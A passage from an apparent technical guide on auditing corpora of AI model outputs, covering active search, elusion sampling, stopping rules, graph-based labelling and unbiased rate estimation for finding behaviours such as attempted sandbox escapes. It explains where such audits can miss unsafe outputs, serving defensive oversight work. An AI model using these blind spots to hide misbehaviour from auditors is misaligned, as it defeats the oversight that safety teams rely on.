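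The gain from planning ahead can be much larger. Garnett and colleagues call a set of outputs that all share a label a clump. Suppose a corpus has 100 clumps of 100 outputs, each clump with a 1% chance of being unsafe, and 100 isolated outputs, each with a 1.1% chance. The budget is 100 reviews. An auditor who always reads the output most likely to be unsafe reads all the isolated ones and finds 1.1 unsafe outputs on average. An auditor who plans two reviews ahead reads one output per clump until one is unsafe, then uses the remaining reviews on that clump, and finds about 37 on average.

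Planning two reviews ahead can fail in the same way. If the corpus also has 100 pairs, each with a 1.1% chance of being unsafe, an auditor using a two-review plan ranks a pair slightly above a clump of 100, because the plan counts at most two finds from either. The auditor then reads the pairs and finds only about two unsafe outputs on average. Planning three reviews ahead brings the average back to about 37. Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two planning lengths and any factor, there is a problem where the longer plan finds more targets than the shorter one by more than that factor.

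### Searching for conference papers

The gains were smaller on real data. Garnett and colleagues searched a citation network of 38,079 papers for the 2,198 that had appeared at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. They gave each unread paper the probability

(0.1 + targets among its reviewed neighbours) / (1 + reviewed neighbours),

counting only its 50 nearest neighbours. A paper with no reviewed neighbours therefore had a 10% chance of being a target. One reviewed neighbour raised this to 55% if it was a target and lowered it to 5% if it was not.

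Each search began with one known target and made 500 queries. Over ten runs, the searches found an average of 167 targets with one-step planning, 180 with two-step and 187 with three-step. Random choice would have found about 29. Most of the benefit came from using the neighbours' labels, and planning three steps ahead instead of one added another 12%. An auditor with no known unsafe output would have a harder start, because each safe verdict would only lower the probability that nearby outputs are unsafe.

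Planning also takes much computation, since the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. Garnett and colleagues estimate that one three-step decision on this network would have taken about 146 days. They reduced it to 15 seconds by ruling out papers whose probability of being a target was too low for them to be the best choice. This shortcut requires that a "not a target" verdict never raises another item's probability. A block model can break that condition. In the *David Copperfield* network, for example, finding that one word is a noun makes its neighbours more likely to be adjectives.

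The separate surveying test used 75 queries. After each query, Garnett and colleagues calculated how likely the true share of NIPS papers was under the model's current probability distribution. The surveying rule, random choice and uncertainty sampling performed similarly at first, but the surveying rule then did clearly better. This measure is higher when the distribution is both narrow and close to the true share. It doesn't show how often a 95% interval from the method would contain the true share.

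### Planning for the whole budget

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) prove in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* that no search method with a practical running time can guarantee finding any fixed fraction of the targets that a perfectly planned search would find. In their proof, a small set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets, and a fast method is very unlikely to discover the code.

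They propose an approximation that works well in practice. For each candidate, the program assumes that the auditor will read it, see the verdict, and then spend the whole remaining budget at once on the likeliest outputs. The candidate's score is

p + the expected sum of the highest remaining probabilities,

with one probability in the sum for each review left. Take the corpus of 1,000 templates, each with a 1% chance of being wholly unsafe, and add one isolated output with a 2% chance. With 300 reviews left, an output from a template scores about 4.0 and the isolated output about 3.0, so the auditor reads from a template. With one review left, the auditor reads the isolated output.

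Jiang and colleagues tested this on 120 drug-discovery searches, each with more than 100,000 compounds of which less than 1.5% were active. They described the compounds in two ways and allowed 500 tests per search.

| Method | Active compounds found, first description | Active compounds found, second description |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest compound next | 289 | 255 |
| Planning two tests ahead | 297 | 261 |
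| Planning for the whole budget | 303 | 276 |

The method explores more when the budget is larger. In a search for glass-forming alloys, it found 94.5 targets in the first 100 tests when that was the whole budget, but only 89 when 800 more tests were to follow. After all 900 tests, it had found 815, compared with 798 for always choosing the alloy most likely to form glass.

Several reviewers working at once would lose some of this benefit. On ten of the drug searches, the best method made about 295 finds when it chose compounds one at a time, but 264 when it chose them in batches of 100. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) instead aims to reduce computation by training a neural network to imitate this kind of planner.

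Jiang and colleagues warn that planning ahead might hurt if the model is wrong. In an audit, a reviewer who plans around groups of unsafe outputs that don't exist would pass over likely unsafe outputs to look for those groups.

The number of unsafe outputs found can also be a poor measure of how useful a search is to a safety team. If a group of 100 similar outputs is all unsafe, reviewers who have found one can add 99 more finds by reading the rest, but the team may learn nothing new about the fault. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives less credit for repeated finds of one kind, so the search favours other kinds. It assumes that the number of kinds is known in advance, but an auditor looking for unfamiliar misbehaviour won't know this.

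### Counting with a Gaussian random field

V-optimality minimizes the trace of Σ, the posterior covariance matrix of the unread outputs' scores. Ma and colleagues show that counting requires a different criterion. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so the auditor should minimize

1ᵀΣ1,

where 1 is a column of ones and the product adds up every entry of Σ. Gadde and Ortega (2015), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Sampling Theory of Graph Signals*, call this Σ-optimality and note that it matches the goal of active surveying.

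Reading output v lowers the two quantities by different amounts:

trace: Σ_u (Σ_uv)² / Σ_vv

survey variance: (Σ_u Σ_uv)² / Σ_vv

The trace formula squares each covariance and then adds the squares, while the survey formula adds the covariances first and then squares the total. Reading an isolated output with variance 2 lowers both the trace and the survey variance by 2²/2 = 2. In a group of five outputs, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.4 with each of the others, reading one member lowers the trace by 1 + 4 × 0.4² = 1.64 and the survey variance by (1 + 4 × 0.4)² = 6.76. The isolated output is therefore the better choice under V-optimality, but the group member is better for counting.

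The difference grows with group size. The last two rows of this table are for the linked pair and the group of 100 from the previous section, with δ = 0.5 for every output.

| Output read | Drop in trace | Drop in survey variance |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, variance 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One of five, covariance 0.4 | 1.64 | 6.76 |
| One of a linked pair | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| One of 100 linked outputs | 1.34 | 134 |

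Unlike V-optimality, the survey criterion ranks the group of 100 above the pair without adjustment to δ. Small errors in the same direction add up across 100 outputs, so they affect a total much more than any single prediction. Ma and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee also holds for this criterion.

### Why neither result is a measured rate

A search's hit rate, the share of unsafe outputs among those it selects, can differ widely from the misbehaviour rate across all outputs. In the citation network, 187 of the 500 papers read with three-step planning were targets, or 37%, compared with 5.8% of the whole network. The search barely lowered the share among the unread papers, about 5.4% of which were still targets. A low hit rate can also mislead, because a long run of safe verdicts may mean only that the auditor has exhausted the clusters around earlier finds. An auditor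 can correct for unequal selection if every output had a known chance of review, but a rule that always takes the top-scoring output doesn't give every output such a chance.

An active survey estimates the rate of unsafe outputs, but its error bar is calculated from the auditor's model. Suppose the auditor assumes that each of the 1,000 templates is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and reads one random output from each. Under that model, the estimated number of unsafe outputs has zero variance. If 20 templates are in fact half unsafe and the rest are safe, the estimate is still correct on average, but its real standard error is about 224 outputs, or 0.22 percentage points on a true rate of 1%.

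The error could be worse if the auditor reads the most typical output from each template, which a rule that favours well-connected outputs might select. If the unsafe half of each bad template consists of its less typical outputs, every verdict will be "safe", and the model will estimate a misbehaviour rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Two corpora can have the same labels on every output the search selected, while the unselected outputs are all safe in one corpus and all unsafe in the other. An auditor who sees only the selected outputs' labels can't tell the two corpora apart. Without assumptions about how labels relate, the auditor therefore can't rule out that every unselected output is unsafe, and has to sample from those outputs to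 learn more.

### Sampling the unread remainder

Lawyers have faced this problem for years. In US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from collections of millions, and software helps choose which ones people read. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) describes a ruling in which Judge Iain Johnston asked, "How do we know we are done?" and whether the parties were comfortable with what they had missed. Part of his answer was an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search left out to estimate elusion, the share of those documents that are relevant. FindLaw's text of a later ruling, in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, shows that a court had ordered such a test on documents that matched none of a set of search queries.

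An auditor of AI outputs can do the same. Suppose the auditor uses a search to pick 500 of 100,000 outputs to read, and 100 of them are unsafe. The auditor then reads 300 random outputs from the other 99,500 and finds none unsafe. With 95% confidence, the search missed no more than about 990 unsafe outputs. Adding the 100 already found gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the misbehaviour rate. This bound doesn't depend on the similarity graph or on how the search picked the first 500.

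A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the unsafe outputs. Recall is the share of all unsafe outputs that the search found, and here the test shows only that it is at least about 9% (100 out of 1,090). In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn lawyers not to treat 3% elusion as 97% recall, because elusion is a share of the discarded documents and recall is a share of the relevant ones. The difference matters most when relevant documents are rare.

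Showing that the search missed almost nothing takes many reviews. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than ten of the remaining 99,500 outputs are unsafe, the auditor would need to read about 25,800 of them, chosen at random, and find none unsafe. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that cleverer selection can't reduce this number much unless the auditor makes assumptions about the labels. Without such assumptions, any valid method must review on the order of N₀/m of the N₀ remaining outputs to rule out m or more unsafe ones.

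In the proof, m unsafe outputs are hidden at random in a clean remainder. If the auditor reads T outputs from it, the chance of reading any hidden one is at most mT/N₀. If the auditor reads none of them, the audit runs exactly as it would on the clean remainder and reaches the same reassuring conclusion. In this example, a method with a 5% error rate that succeeds at least 95% of the time on a clean remainder must read about 9,000 outputs on average. A graph can reduce this number further only if the auditor relies on the graph's assumptions.

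A count can also miss unsafe outputs that reviewers mistakenly labelled safe. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that an elusion sample may cover only unread documents, leaving out relevant ones that reviewers wrongly rejected. An auditor could draw a second random sample from the outputs labelled safe and have a more careful panel read it.

### Checking more than once

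*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that repeating an elusion test until one finds nothing unsafe makes the result too optimistic. An auditor might naturally do this, searching around each unsafe output found and then testing again. Suppose 1% of the remainder is unsafe and each test samples 300 outputs at random. One test has about a 5% chance of finding nothing by luck. If the rate stays near 1% and the auditor allows up to five tests, the chance that at least one finds nothing is about 22%.

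One solution is to decide in advance how many tests to run and make each one stricter. Five tests with a 1% error rate each keep the total error rate within 5%, but each test then needs 459 reviews instead of 299 to rule out an unsafe-output rate of 1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that every round needs a newly labelled random sample. Once an unsafe output from one test has guided the search, reviewers can't also use that test to certify the result.

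Lewis and colleagues propose another solution, in which the auditor draws a random sample before the search starts and sets aside the unsafe outputs in it. The search team doesn't know which these are, and the auditor stops the search once the team has independently found enough of them. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the team must find all of them if 14 were set aside, 28 if there were 30, or 135 if there were 158. A search with only 80% recall would have a 0.8¹⁴ chance, or about 4.4%, of finding all 14.

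The number required is fixed in advance, so checking progress after every review doesn't bias the result. Larger set-aside samples let the search stop earlier. For one topic in a test on news articles, the worst of 100 runs took 14 times as much reviewing with 14 set-aside documents as with 30.

Finding even 14 unsafe outputs this way would take an auditor about 1,400 random reviews if 1% of outputs were unsafe, and about 14,000 if 0.1% were. METR's check on the Hugging Face transcripts used a similar idea but avoided this long search, because the message board supplied a list of relevant messages to sample from.

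### Stopping when the decision is clear

Other stopping rules use a model to reduce the amount of review needed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) estimates the total number of relevant documents from the progress of the review, and can require that estimate to be stable before the review stops. This needs no separate random sample, but the estimate, like an active survey's error bar, can be unreliable if the model is wrong.

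Some recent work on medical reviews questions whether recall is the right target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) argues that a recall target can force people to keep reading after the answer to the medical question has settled, and proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also accounts for the decision-maker's costs and risks. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly reject a fixed recall threshold for lawsuits, and advise the parties to agree before the review starts on what would count as complete.

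Suppose a company has ruled out releasing an AI model if more than ten of the 100,000 outputs contain an attempted sandbox escape. Once a search has found 11, the auditor can stop, regardless of how the search chose which outputs to review. If a search of 500 outputs has found only four, the auditor still has to show that no more than six remain. Without relying on a model of the labels, this would take a random review of about 34,600 of the remaining outputs, and every output reviewed would have to be safe.

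## How many reviews a graph can save

The review counts at the end of the previous section do not rely on any assumption about how labels relate. If linked outputs tend to share a label, an auditor may need far fewer reviews, and theorists have calculated how many fewer for certain kinds of graph. Most of their results are about labelling every output correctly, a stricter goal than estimating the misbehaviour rate.

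### When the graph can do without labels

Gadde, En Gad and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning for Community Detection in Stochastic Block Models*, study a block model with 2n nodes in two equal groups. Two nodes have an edge with probability a ln(n)/n if they are in the same group and b ln(n)/n if they are not, where a is larger than b. Earlier researchers had proved that, as n grows, the graph alone is enough to put every node in the right group if and only if

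D = (√a − √b)² ≥ 1.

Below this threshold, a few outputs have more neighbours with the other label than with their own, by chance. In a corpus of 100,000 outputs, half of them unsafe, with b = 2 and a = 5.83, D is 1 and an output has on average 63 neighbours with its own label and 22 with the other. The expected number of such outputs is then only about 0.1. If a is 4.5, D is 0.5, the averages are 49 and 22, and the expected number is about 40, all of which would be guessed wrong even by someone who knew all the other labels.

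So a few reviews are enough, but only if they cover the right outputs. Reading half the corpus at random would still leave about 20 of the 40 unread. Avrachenkov and Dreveton cite a 2018 proof that the threshold stays the same even if reviewers label a constant share of the nodes at random.

Gadde and colleagues instead choose which nodes to review. They first divide the graph into two groups without any labels. For each node, they subtract the number of neighbours in the other group from the number in its own group, then review the nodes with the smallest differences. The first division can misplace only nodes like these, so the reviews correct its mistakes.

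They prove two limits for a budget of n^s labels. No method can label everything correctly if s is below 1 − D, so at D = 0.5 the budget must grow at least as fast as the square root of n. Their own method succeeds if s is at least 1 − δ, where

δ = R² / [2(a + b + R)] and R = 2(a − b) − 1/3 − √(2(a + b) + 1/9),

as long as R is positive. In both cases the required share of the corpus shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows, but in the second it shrinks slowly. In simulations with D = 0.5, the guarantee asked for 56% of the nodes at n = 1,000 and still 51% at n = 4,000. The method actually needed far fewer.

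*Query-Limited Community Recovery in Stochastic Block Models* proves a similar advantage for queries that reveal edges. When the number of queries is a vanishing share of the number of nodes, spreading them evenly over a partly observed graph doesn't help, but directing them at the uncertain nodes can make exact recovery of the communities possible.

The assumption of equal groups is a serious limitation for audits. With the same edge probabilities (a = 4.5) and a 1% misbehaviour rate, an unsafe output would have, on average, about one unsafe neighbour and 43 safe ones. Nearly every unsafe output would have more safe neighbours than unsafe ones, so the formula for D would no longer apply.

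### Good and bad lists of the same length

*Large Deviations of Semi-supervised Learning in the Stochastic Block Model* (Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2021) compares all the sets of nodes that a fixed budget could cover, using a block model with two groups, many edges and known edge probabilities. In a large graph, almost all sets of a given size are about equally informative, but a very small fraction are much more or much less informative. An auditor is very unlikely to find one of the best sets by chance, which is a good argument for choosing reviews by calculation.

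Choosing a set by calculation can also give worse predictions than choosing one at random. Cui and colleagues searched for good sets using two scores, the accuracy of the resulting predictions and the free energy, a quantity from statistical physics that is easier to analyse and that earlier work had proposed as a stand-in for accuracy. On a graph of 1,000 nodes with a weak signal, the best sets under the two scores differed at budgets below about 60% of the nodes. Below about 30%, the sets with the highest free energy gave less accurate predictions than random sets. When the signal was stronger, the best sets differed only at budgets below about 30%.

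Audit budgets are usually far below 30% of the corpus, so choosing outputs by a score that seems to measure information could do worse than choosing at random if the graph is noisy. Cui and colleagues' search used the true labels of all the nodes, which an auditor doesn't have, so its results show how good or bad a set can be but don't give auditors a way to find a good one.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

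Avrachenkov and Dreveton calculate how well a graph can make up for an unreliable reviewer. In their model, the reviewer labels a node correctly with probability η₁, labels it wrongly with probability η₀, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. They prove that the share of unlabelled nodes their method gets wrong is at most a constant times

1 / [(η₁ + η₀)(η₁ − η₀)² d],

where d is the average degree, if the strength of the groups and the weight given to the labels stay fixed. For the same number of labels, this bound is about 1.6 times as large when 10% of them are wrong as when none are, and 25 times as large when 40% are wrong. The constant is unknown, so the bound can't tell an auditor how many outputs to review. It does imply that, if the average degree keeps growing and wrong labels are rare enough, the method can label all but a vanishing share of nodes correctly from a vanishing share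 of labels.

Avrachenkov and Dreveton's method can overrule a label that conflicts with the graph. They tested it on 1,000 images of handwritten 2s and 4s, of which 24 were labelled correctly and 16 wrongly. A method that treated every label as certain did little better than guessing on the 16 wrongly labelled images, and the wrong labels also made its predictions for the unlabelled images less accurate. Avrachenkov and Dreveton's method corrected many of the wrong labels and was about equally accurate on all the images, but it also overruled a few correct labels.

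Overruling correct labels is a bigger problem in an audit. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time, so an unsafe verdict multiplies the odds by 9. In the example with a = 4.5 and b = 2, each safe neighbour divides the odds by 2.25. Three more safe neighbours than unsafe ones would outweigh the verdict, and the method would relabel a truly unsafe output as safe because it differs from its neighbours. Trusting every verdict doesn't work either, because in 300 random reviews of a corpus with a 1% misbehaviour rate, this reviewer would raise about 30 false alarms and correctly flag about three outputs. Having someone reread all 33 would be safer than using the graph to relabel them.

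### Finding the border between safe and unsafe

Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S2*, don't assume that a block model or any other random process produced the graph. Their algorithm, S², looks for the edges that join a safe output to an unsafe one. If the auditor finds all of these edges and removes them, each remaining connected piece of the graph has a single label. The algorithm works as follows:

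1. Read random outputs until a path in the graph connects a safe one to an unsafe one.
2. Among all such paths, take the shortest and read the output at its midpoint.
3. Remove every edge between an output found safe and one found unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no path connects outputs with opposite labels, then go back to step 1.

The midpoint's label shows which half of the path must contain a change from safe to unsafe, so the auditor needs at most eight reviews to find one crossing edge on a path of 100 edges. After the auditor removes that edge, the next-shortest path usually runs right beside it. The following reviews therefore move along the border, which Dasarathy and colleagues compare to unzipping.

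They prove that S² finds the whole border with probability at least 1 − ε if the budget is at least

ln(1/(βε)) / ln(1/(1 − β)) + m(⌈log₂ N⌉ − ⌈log₂ κ⌉) + B(⌈log₂ κ⌉ + 1),

where N is the number of outputs and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The first term covers the random reviews. A region is a connected set of outputs with the same label, and β is the smallest region's share of the corpus. If β is small, this term is about ln(1/(βε))/β, so halving the size of the smallest region slightly more than doubles the number of random reviews.

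The second term covers the search for the first crossing edge on each of m separate borders. It is usually small, because doubling the corpus adds only one review per border.

The third term accounts for finding the rest of the border. B is the number of outputs with at least one neighbour of the opposite label, and κ is the longest detour from one crossing edge to the next. B is smaller when unsafe outputs mostly have unsafe neighbours than when they are scattered among safe ones.

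### One compact group or a thousand single outputs

Suppose the 100,000 outputs form a grid of 250 by 400, with each output linked to those directly above, below, left and right of it. Again 1,000 outputs are unsafe. If they form a single block of 25 by 40 away from the grid's edge, 126 of them lie on the border, along with 130 safe outputs, so B is 256. Here κ is 3. The table gives the bound at ε = 5% for this arrangement of the unsafe outputs and two others.

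| Arrangement of unsafe outputs | Random reviews | First crossing edges | Rest of the border | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block of 25 by 40 | 757 | 15 | 768 | 1,540 |
| Ten separate blocks of 10 by 10 | 9,899 | 150 | 2,280 | 12,329 |
| 1,000 single outputs, well apart | More than the corpus | 15,000 | 15,000 | All 100,000 |

With one block, the auditor can label the whole corpus by reading about 1.5% of it, and can infer without reading them that 874 outputs inside the block are unsafe. Even the 1.5% figure is pessimistic, because 299 random reviews are enough for a 95% chance of hitting the block. For comparison, simple random sampling needed about 8,700 reviews to estimate a 1% rate to within a fifth of its value.

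With ten blocks, S² needs more reviews than that random sample, though it still labels every output. With 1,000 single unsafe outputs, the graph is useless. Even after finding 999 of them, the auditor couldn't tell where the last one was, because every unread output would have the same kind of neighbours.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which row of the table applies. S² has no natural stopping point, and after tracing one block it goes back to random reviews in case there are others. Dasarathy and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop by using outside knowledge of the border or group sizes, or by setting aside some random labels and stopping once the predictions match them well. The second test is weak if misbehaviour is rare, because predicting "safe" for every output would also match most of the labels.

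The number of outputs on the border is also a lower limit on how many reviews any method needs to be certain of every label. In the experiments, S² often came close to this limit.

| Graph | Nodes | Nodes on the border | Average reviews by S² | Average reviews by Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid | 225 | 68 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| Handwritten 1s and 2s | 400 | 92 | 96.4 | 102.6 |
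| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 400 | 290 | 290.6 | 292.3 |
| US congressional voting records | 380 | 234 | 235.8 | 236.2 |

Both digit graphs joined each image to its ten nearest neighbours, as an auditor might join transcripts. Because 4s and 9s look alike, most of those images had a neighbour of the other digit, and even a nearly perfect method saved only 27% of the reviews. Harmful answers that closely resemble harmless ones could create the same problem. Zhu and colleagues' method did almost as well as S². It tends to trace one border, which was a weakness on Jun and Nowak's chain of 18 nodes but not here, where the whole task was tracing borders.

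S² also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Dasarathy and colleagues propose reading each chosen output several times and taking a majority vote. If a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and the corpus has 100,000 outputs, their formula requires 46 readings of each chosen output. The errors must also be independent, which is unlikely if the same person rereads the same transcript or several people follow the same flawed guidelines.

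### The best fixed list is hard to find

An auditor who chooses all the reviews in advance can't use early results to trace the border between safe and unsafe outputs, but a well-chosen list can still save many reviews. *Active Learning on Trees and Graphs* (2013) gives an example with two star-shaped groups whose centres are linked, where every node in a star has the same label. If one star has 99,000 outputs and the other has 1,000, reviewing the two centres is enough to label all of them. Two random reviews would miss the smaller star 98% of the time.

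On most graphs the best list is less obvious. One way to score a list L is by its worst coverage gap, Ψ(L), which John and colleagues use. Each set of unread outputs has a ratio, the weight of the edges leaving the set divided by the number of outputs in it, and Ψ(L) is the lowest of these ratios.

Cohen-Addad, Lattanzi and Meierhans (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Active Learning on Graphs*, prove that finding the list with the highest score is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it on every graph unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Even getting within a certain constant factor of the best score is hard. They also give a fast algorithm that finds a list scoring at least as well as the best list of k reviews, but its list may be longer than k by a factor that grows with log n. For 100,000 outputs the natural logarithm is about 11.5, so matching the best list of 300 could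 take several thousand reviews. John and colleagues keep the budget at k, but their score may be lower than the best by a factor of roughly log^1.5 n, or about 39 for this corpus, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

A high score Ψ(L) limits the number of wrong predictions. Suppose the auditor predicts the unread labels so that as few edges as possible join opposite labels. If c edges join opposite labels in the true labelling, then at most c do in the predicted one. Every edge leaving the set of wrongly predicted outputs joins opposite labels in one of the two labellings, so at most 2c edges leave that set. The number of mistakes is therefore at most 2c/Ψ(L).

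The limit is weak on the grid with one block, where c is 130. With k reviews, at most 4k edges connect reviewed outputs to unreviewed ones, so Ψ can't be higher than 4k/(100,000 − k). For k = 300, this is 0.012, and the limit allows about 21,600 mistakes, while labelling every output safe would make only 1,000. A fixed list needs more than 6,100 reviews to guarantee fewer than 1,000 mistakes. S² can label the whole corpus with 1,540 because it uses earlier verdicts to choose what to review next. A fixed list may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but an auditor can't count on this.

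### Corpora with large savings and corpora with none

A graph can save an auditor the most reviews when unsafe outputs form a few large groups and few outputs have neighbours with the opposite label. A faulty environment that spoils thousands of runs could produce such a group, provided the graph links runs by environment. The corpus of 1,000 wholly safe or wholly unsafe templates is also a good case. No edges join safe and unsafe outputs, so the auditor needs only one review per template. An auditor choosing outputs at random would need about 9,900 reviews to have a 95% chance of reaching every template. If 20 of the templates were half unsafe, all 2,000 of their outputs would have neighbours with the opposite label, and the auditor would have to review at least those outputs to be certain of every label.

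Savings are much smaller when the groups are tiny, even if the graph links their members perfectly. In Anthropic's scan, for instance, linking runs by evaluation partner would have led an auditor from one of the seven runs to the others, but only once the auditor had found the first. The graph can't shorten that first search unless the auditor already has a reason to look in one part of it.

The graph saves no reviews when it has no edges, or when unsafe outputs are isolated from one another and look like their safe neighbours. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* that without edges the number of reviews must grow in proportion to the corpus, even if the auditor accepts a fixed share of wrong labels. An auditor who wants only the misbehaviour rate can avoid this growth by reviewing a random sample, because the precision of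 the estimate depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

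## Unbiased estimates of the misbehaviour rate from adaptively chosen reviews

An auditor can read mostly suspicious outputs and still estimate the misbehaviour rate of the whole corpus. To do so, the auditor must choose outputs at random, with unequal but known chances, and then correct for those chances.

### Counting each review for the outputs it represents

Suppose a filter has marked 1,000 of 10,000 outputs as suspicious. Of these, 200 (20%) are unsafe, as are 9 (0.1%) of the other 9,000, so the misbehaviour rate is 2.09%. The auditor, who doesn't know these numbers, reviews 100 random outputs from each group. On average, 20.1 of the 200 reviewed outputs are unsafe, so the unweighted estimate averages 10.05%, almost five times the true rate. More reviews in the same proportions wouldn't reduce this bias, because the suspicious group would still make up half the sample. Kossen, Farquhar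 and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that such bias does far more harm in testing a model than in training one.

The correction uses each output's inclusion probability π, the known chance that the procedure picks it for review. The estimated rate is

(1/N) Σ y_i / π_i,

where N is the size of the corpus, y_i is the label and the sum covers the reviewed outputs. A suspicious output has π = 1/10, so it counts as 10 outputs, and any other output has π = 1/90, so it counts as 90. The expected total is 20 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 209 unsafe outputs, which gives the true rate of 2.09%. This works for any set of labels. Output i enters the sum with probability π_i and adds y_i/π_i when it does, so on average it adds exactly y_i. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

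In this example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.47 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 200 reviews drawn at random from the whole corpus. The auditor would need about 840 random reviews to match the weighted estimate's precision.

Individual estimates vary unevenly around the average, though. About 90% of the time, the 100 reviews outside the suspicious group find nothing, and the estimate is around 2.0%. Finding one unsafe output there adds 90 to the estimated count and raises the estimated rate by 0.9 percentage points. Even when those reviews find nothing, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 3% outside the suspicious group, or about 270 unsafe outputs, which is more than the 200 inside it. An auditor who mainly wants a low upper bound should therefore use more of the reviews on outputs that look safe. If 180 of the 200 reviews went there and found nothing, the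 bound would fall from 270 to about 150.

The correction works only if the draws are random. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof implies that the labels of hand-picked outputs can't rule out that every other output is unsafe.

### When each verdict changes the next draw

Inclusion probabilities are hard to calculate when each verdict affects later choices, because they depend on every way the audit could have gone. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, avoid this problem by using only the probability of each draw at the moment the auditor makes it.

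Let q_m be the probability with which the auditor drew the m-th output from those still unread, and y_m its label. Then

a_m = y_m / (N q_m) + (y_1 + … + y_(m−1)) / N

is an unbiased estimate of the misbehaviour rate. The sum on the right counts the unsafe outputs that reviewers have already found, and the other term estimates how many remain. After M reviews the auditor has M such estimates. Their simple average is unbiased too, but it gives early reviews more influence than late ones even when every draw is uniform. Farquhar and colleagues remove this imbalance in the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

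estimate = (1/M) Σ v_m y_m, with

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

If every unread output is equally likely to be drawn, all the weights are 1 and LURE is the plain average. In the first of 200 draws from 10,000 outputs, an output with ten times the uniform chance has a weight of about 0.12, and one with a tenth of the uniform chance has a weight of about 9.8. If the label is a severity score instead, LURE estimates average severity.

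Kossen and colleagues built a procedure called active testing on this estimator. Adapted to an audit, it works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model, a cheap predictor of the reviewer's labels, and use it to give every unread output a draw probability.
2. Draw one output and record the probability it had.
3. Have a reviewer label it.
4. Update the surrogate with the new label and repeat until the budget runs out.
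5. Calculate the LURE estimate.

The surrogate can learn from every earlier verdict without biasing the estimate, because each weight accounts for the selection probabilities used for that draw. The budget M appears in every weight, so the auditor should fix it beforehand.

Every unread output must have some chance of being drawn. If the auditor leaves some out, the estimate is too low on average by the number of unsafe outputs among them divided by N. The selection rules in earlier sections don't meet this requirement, because they always read the output with the highest score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest following such a rule most of the time and drawing uniformly with a small probability ε. This removes the bias but wastes reviews. An output that the rule was almost certain to pick has a weight close to zero, so with ε = 10% and 300 reviews, about 30 uniform draws determine nearly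 the whole estimate. Turning the scores into probabilities, so that many high-scoring outputs have a moderate chance of being drawn, is usually better.

### The square-root rule

If the auditor knew all the labels, it would ideally draw only unsafe outputs, each with equal probability. The first draw would then give the exact rate. In practice the auditor has only the surrogate's predicted probability p_i that output i is unsafe.

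The variance of one weighted draw depends on the draw probabilities only through Σ y_i²/q_i. A label of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the expected value of this sum is

Σ p_i / q_i.

The auditor wants to minimise it while keeping the q_i's sum at 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must make no difference, so p_i/q_i² has to be the same for every output. This means

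q_i ∝ √p_i.

An output that is 100 times as likely to be unsafe should have 10 times the chance of review. Kossen and colleagues proposed drawing outputs in proportion to their expected loss, which for yes/no labels is p. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which gives the square-root rule. The table compares the rules on the 10,000 outputs, assuming the surrogate predicts a 20% chance of being unsafe for each suspicious output and 0.1% for each of the others.

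| Draw probability | Expected reviews in the suspicious group, of 200 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all outputs | 20 | 1.0 points |
| Proportional to p | 191 | 1.0 points |
| Proportional to √p | 122 | 0.50 points |

Drawing in proportion to p is no better than drawing uniformly, in this example or any other with yes/no labels and accurate predictions, because Σ p_i/q_i equals N Σ p_i under both rules. Focusing on the outputs most likely to be unsafe makes unsafe ones easier to find, but it leaves so few reviews for the rest that an unsafe output found there has a very large weight.

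### Keeping a share of uniform draws

When the surrogate is confident and wrong, large weights can make the estimate unusable for an auditor, even though it is still right on average. Suppose the surrogate gives each of the 9,000 unsuspicious outputs a one in 100 million chance of being unsafe, but nine of them are unsafe. Under the square-root rule, about 2,499 audits in 2,500 would find none of the nine. In the remaining audit, the one unsafe output found would have a weight of about 448, which would push the estimated misbehaviour rate above 200%.

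The standard remedy is to mix in uniform draws:

q_i = (1 − ε) × (surrogate's draw probability) + ε / (number of unread outputs).

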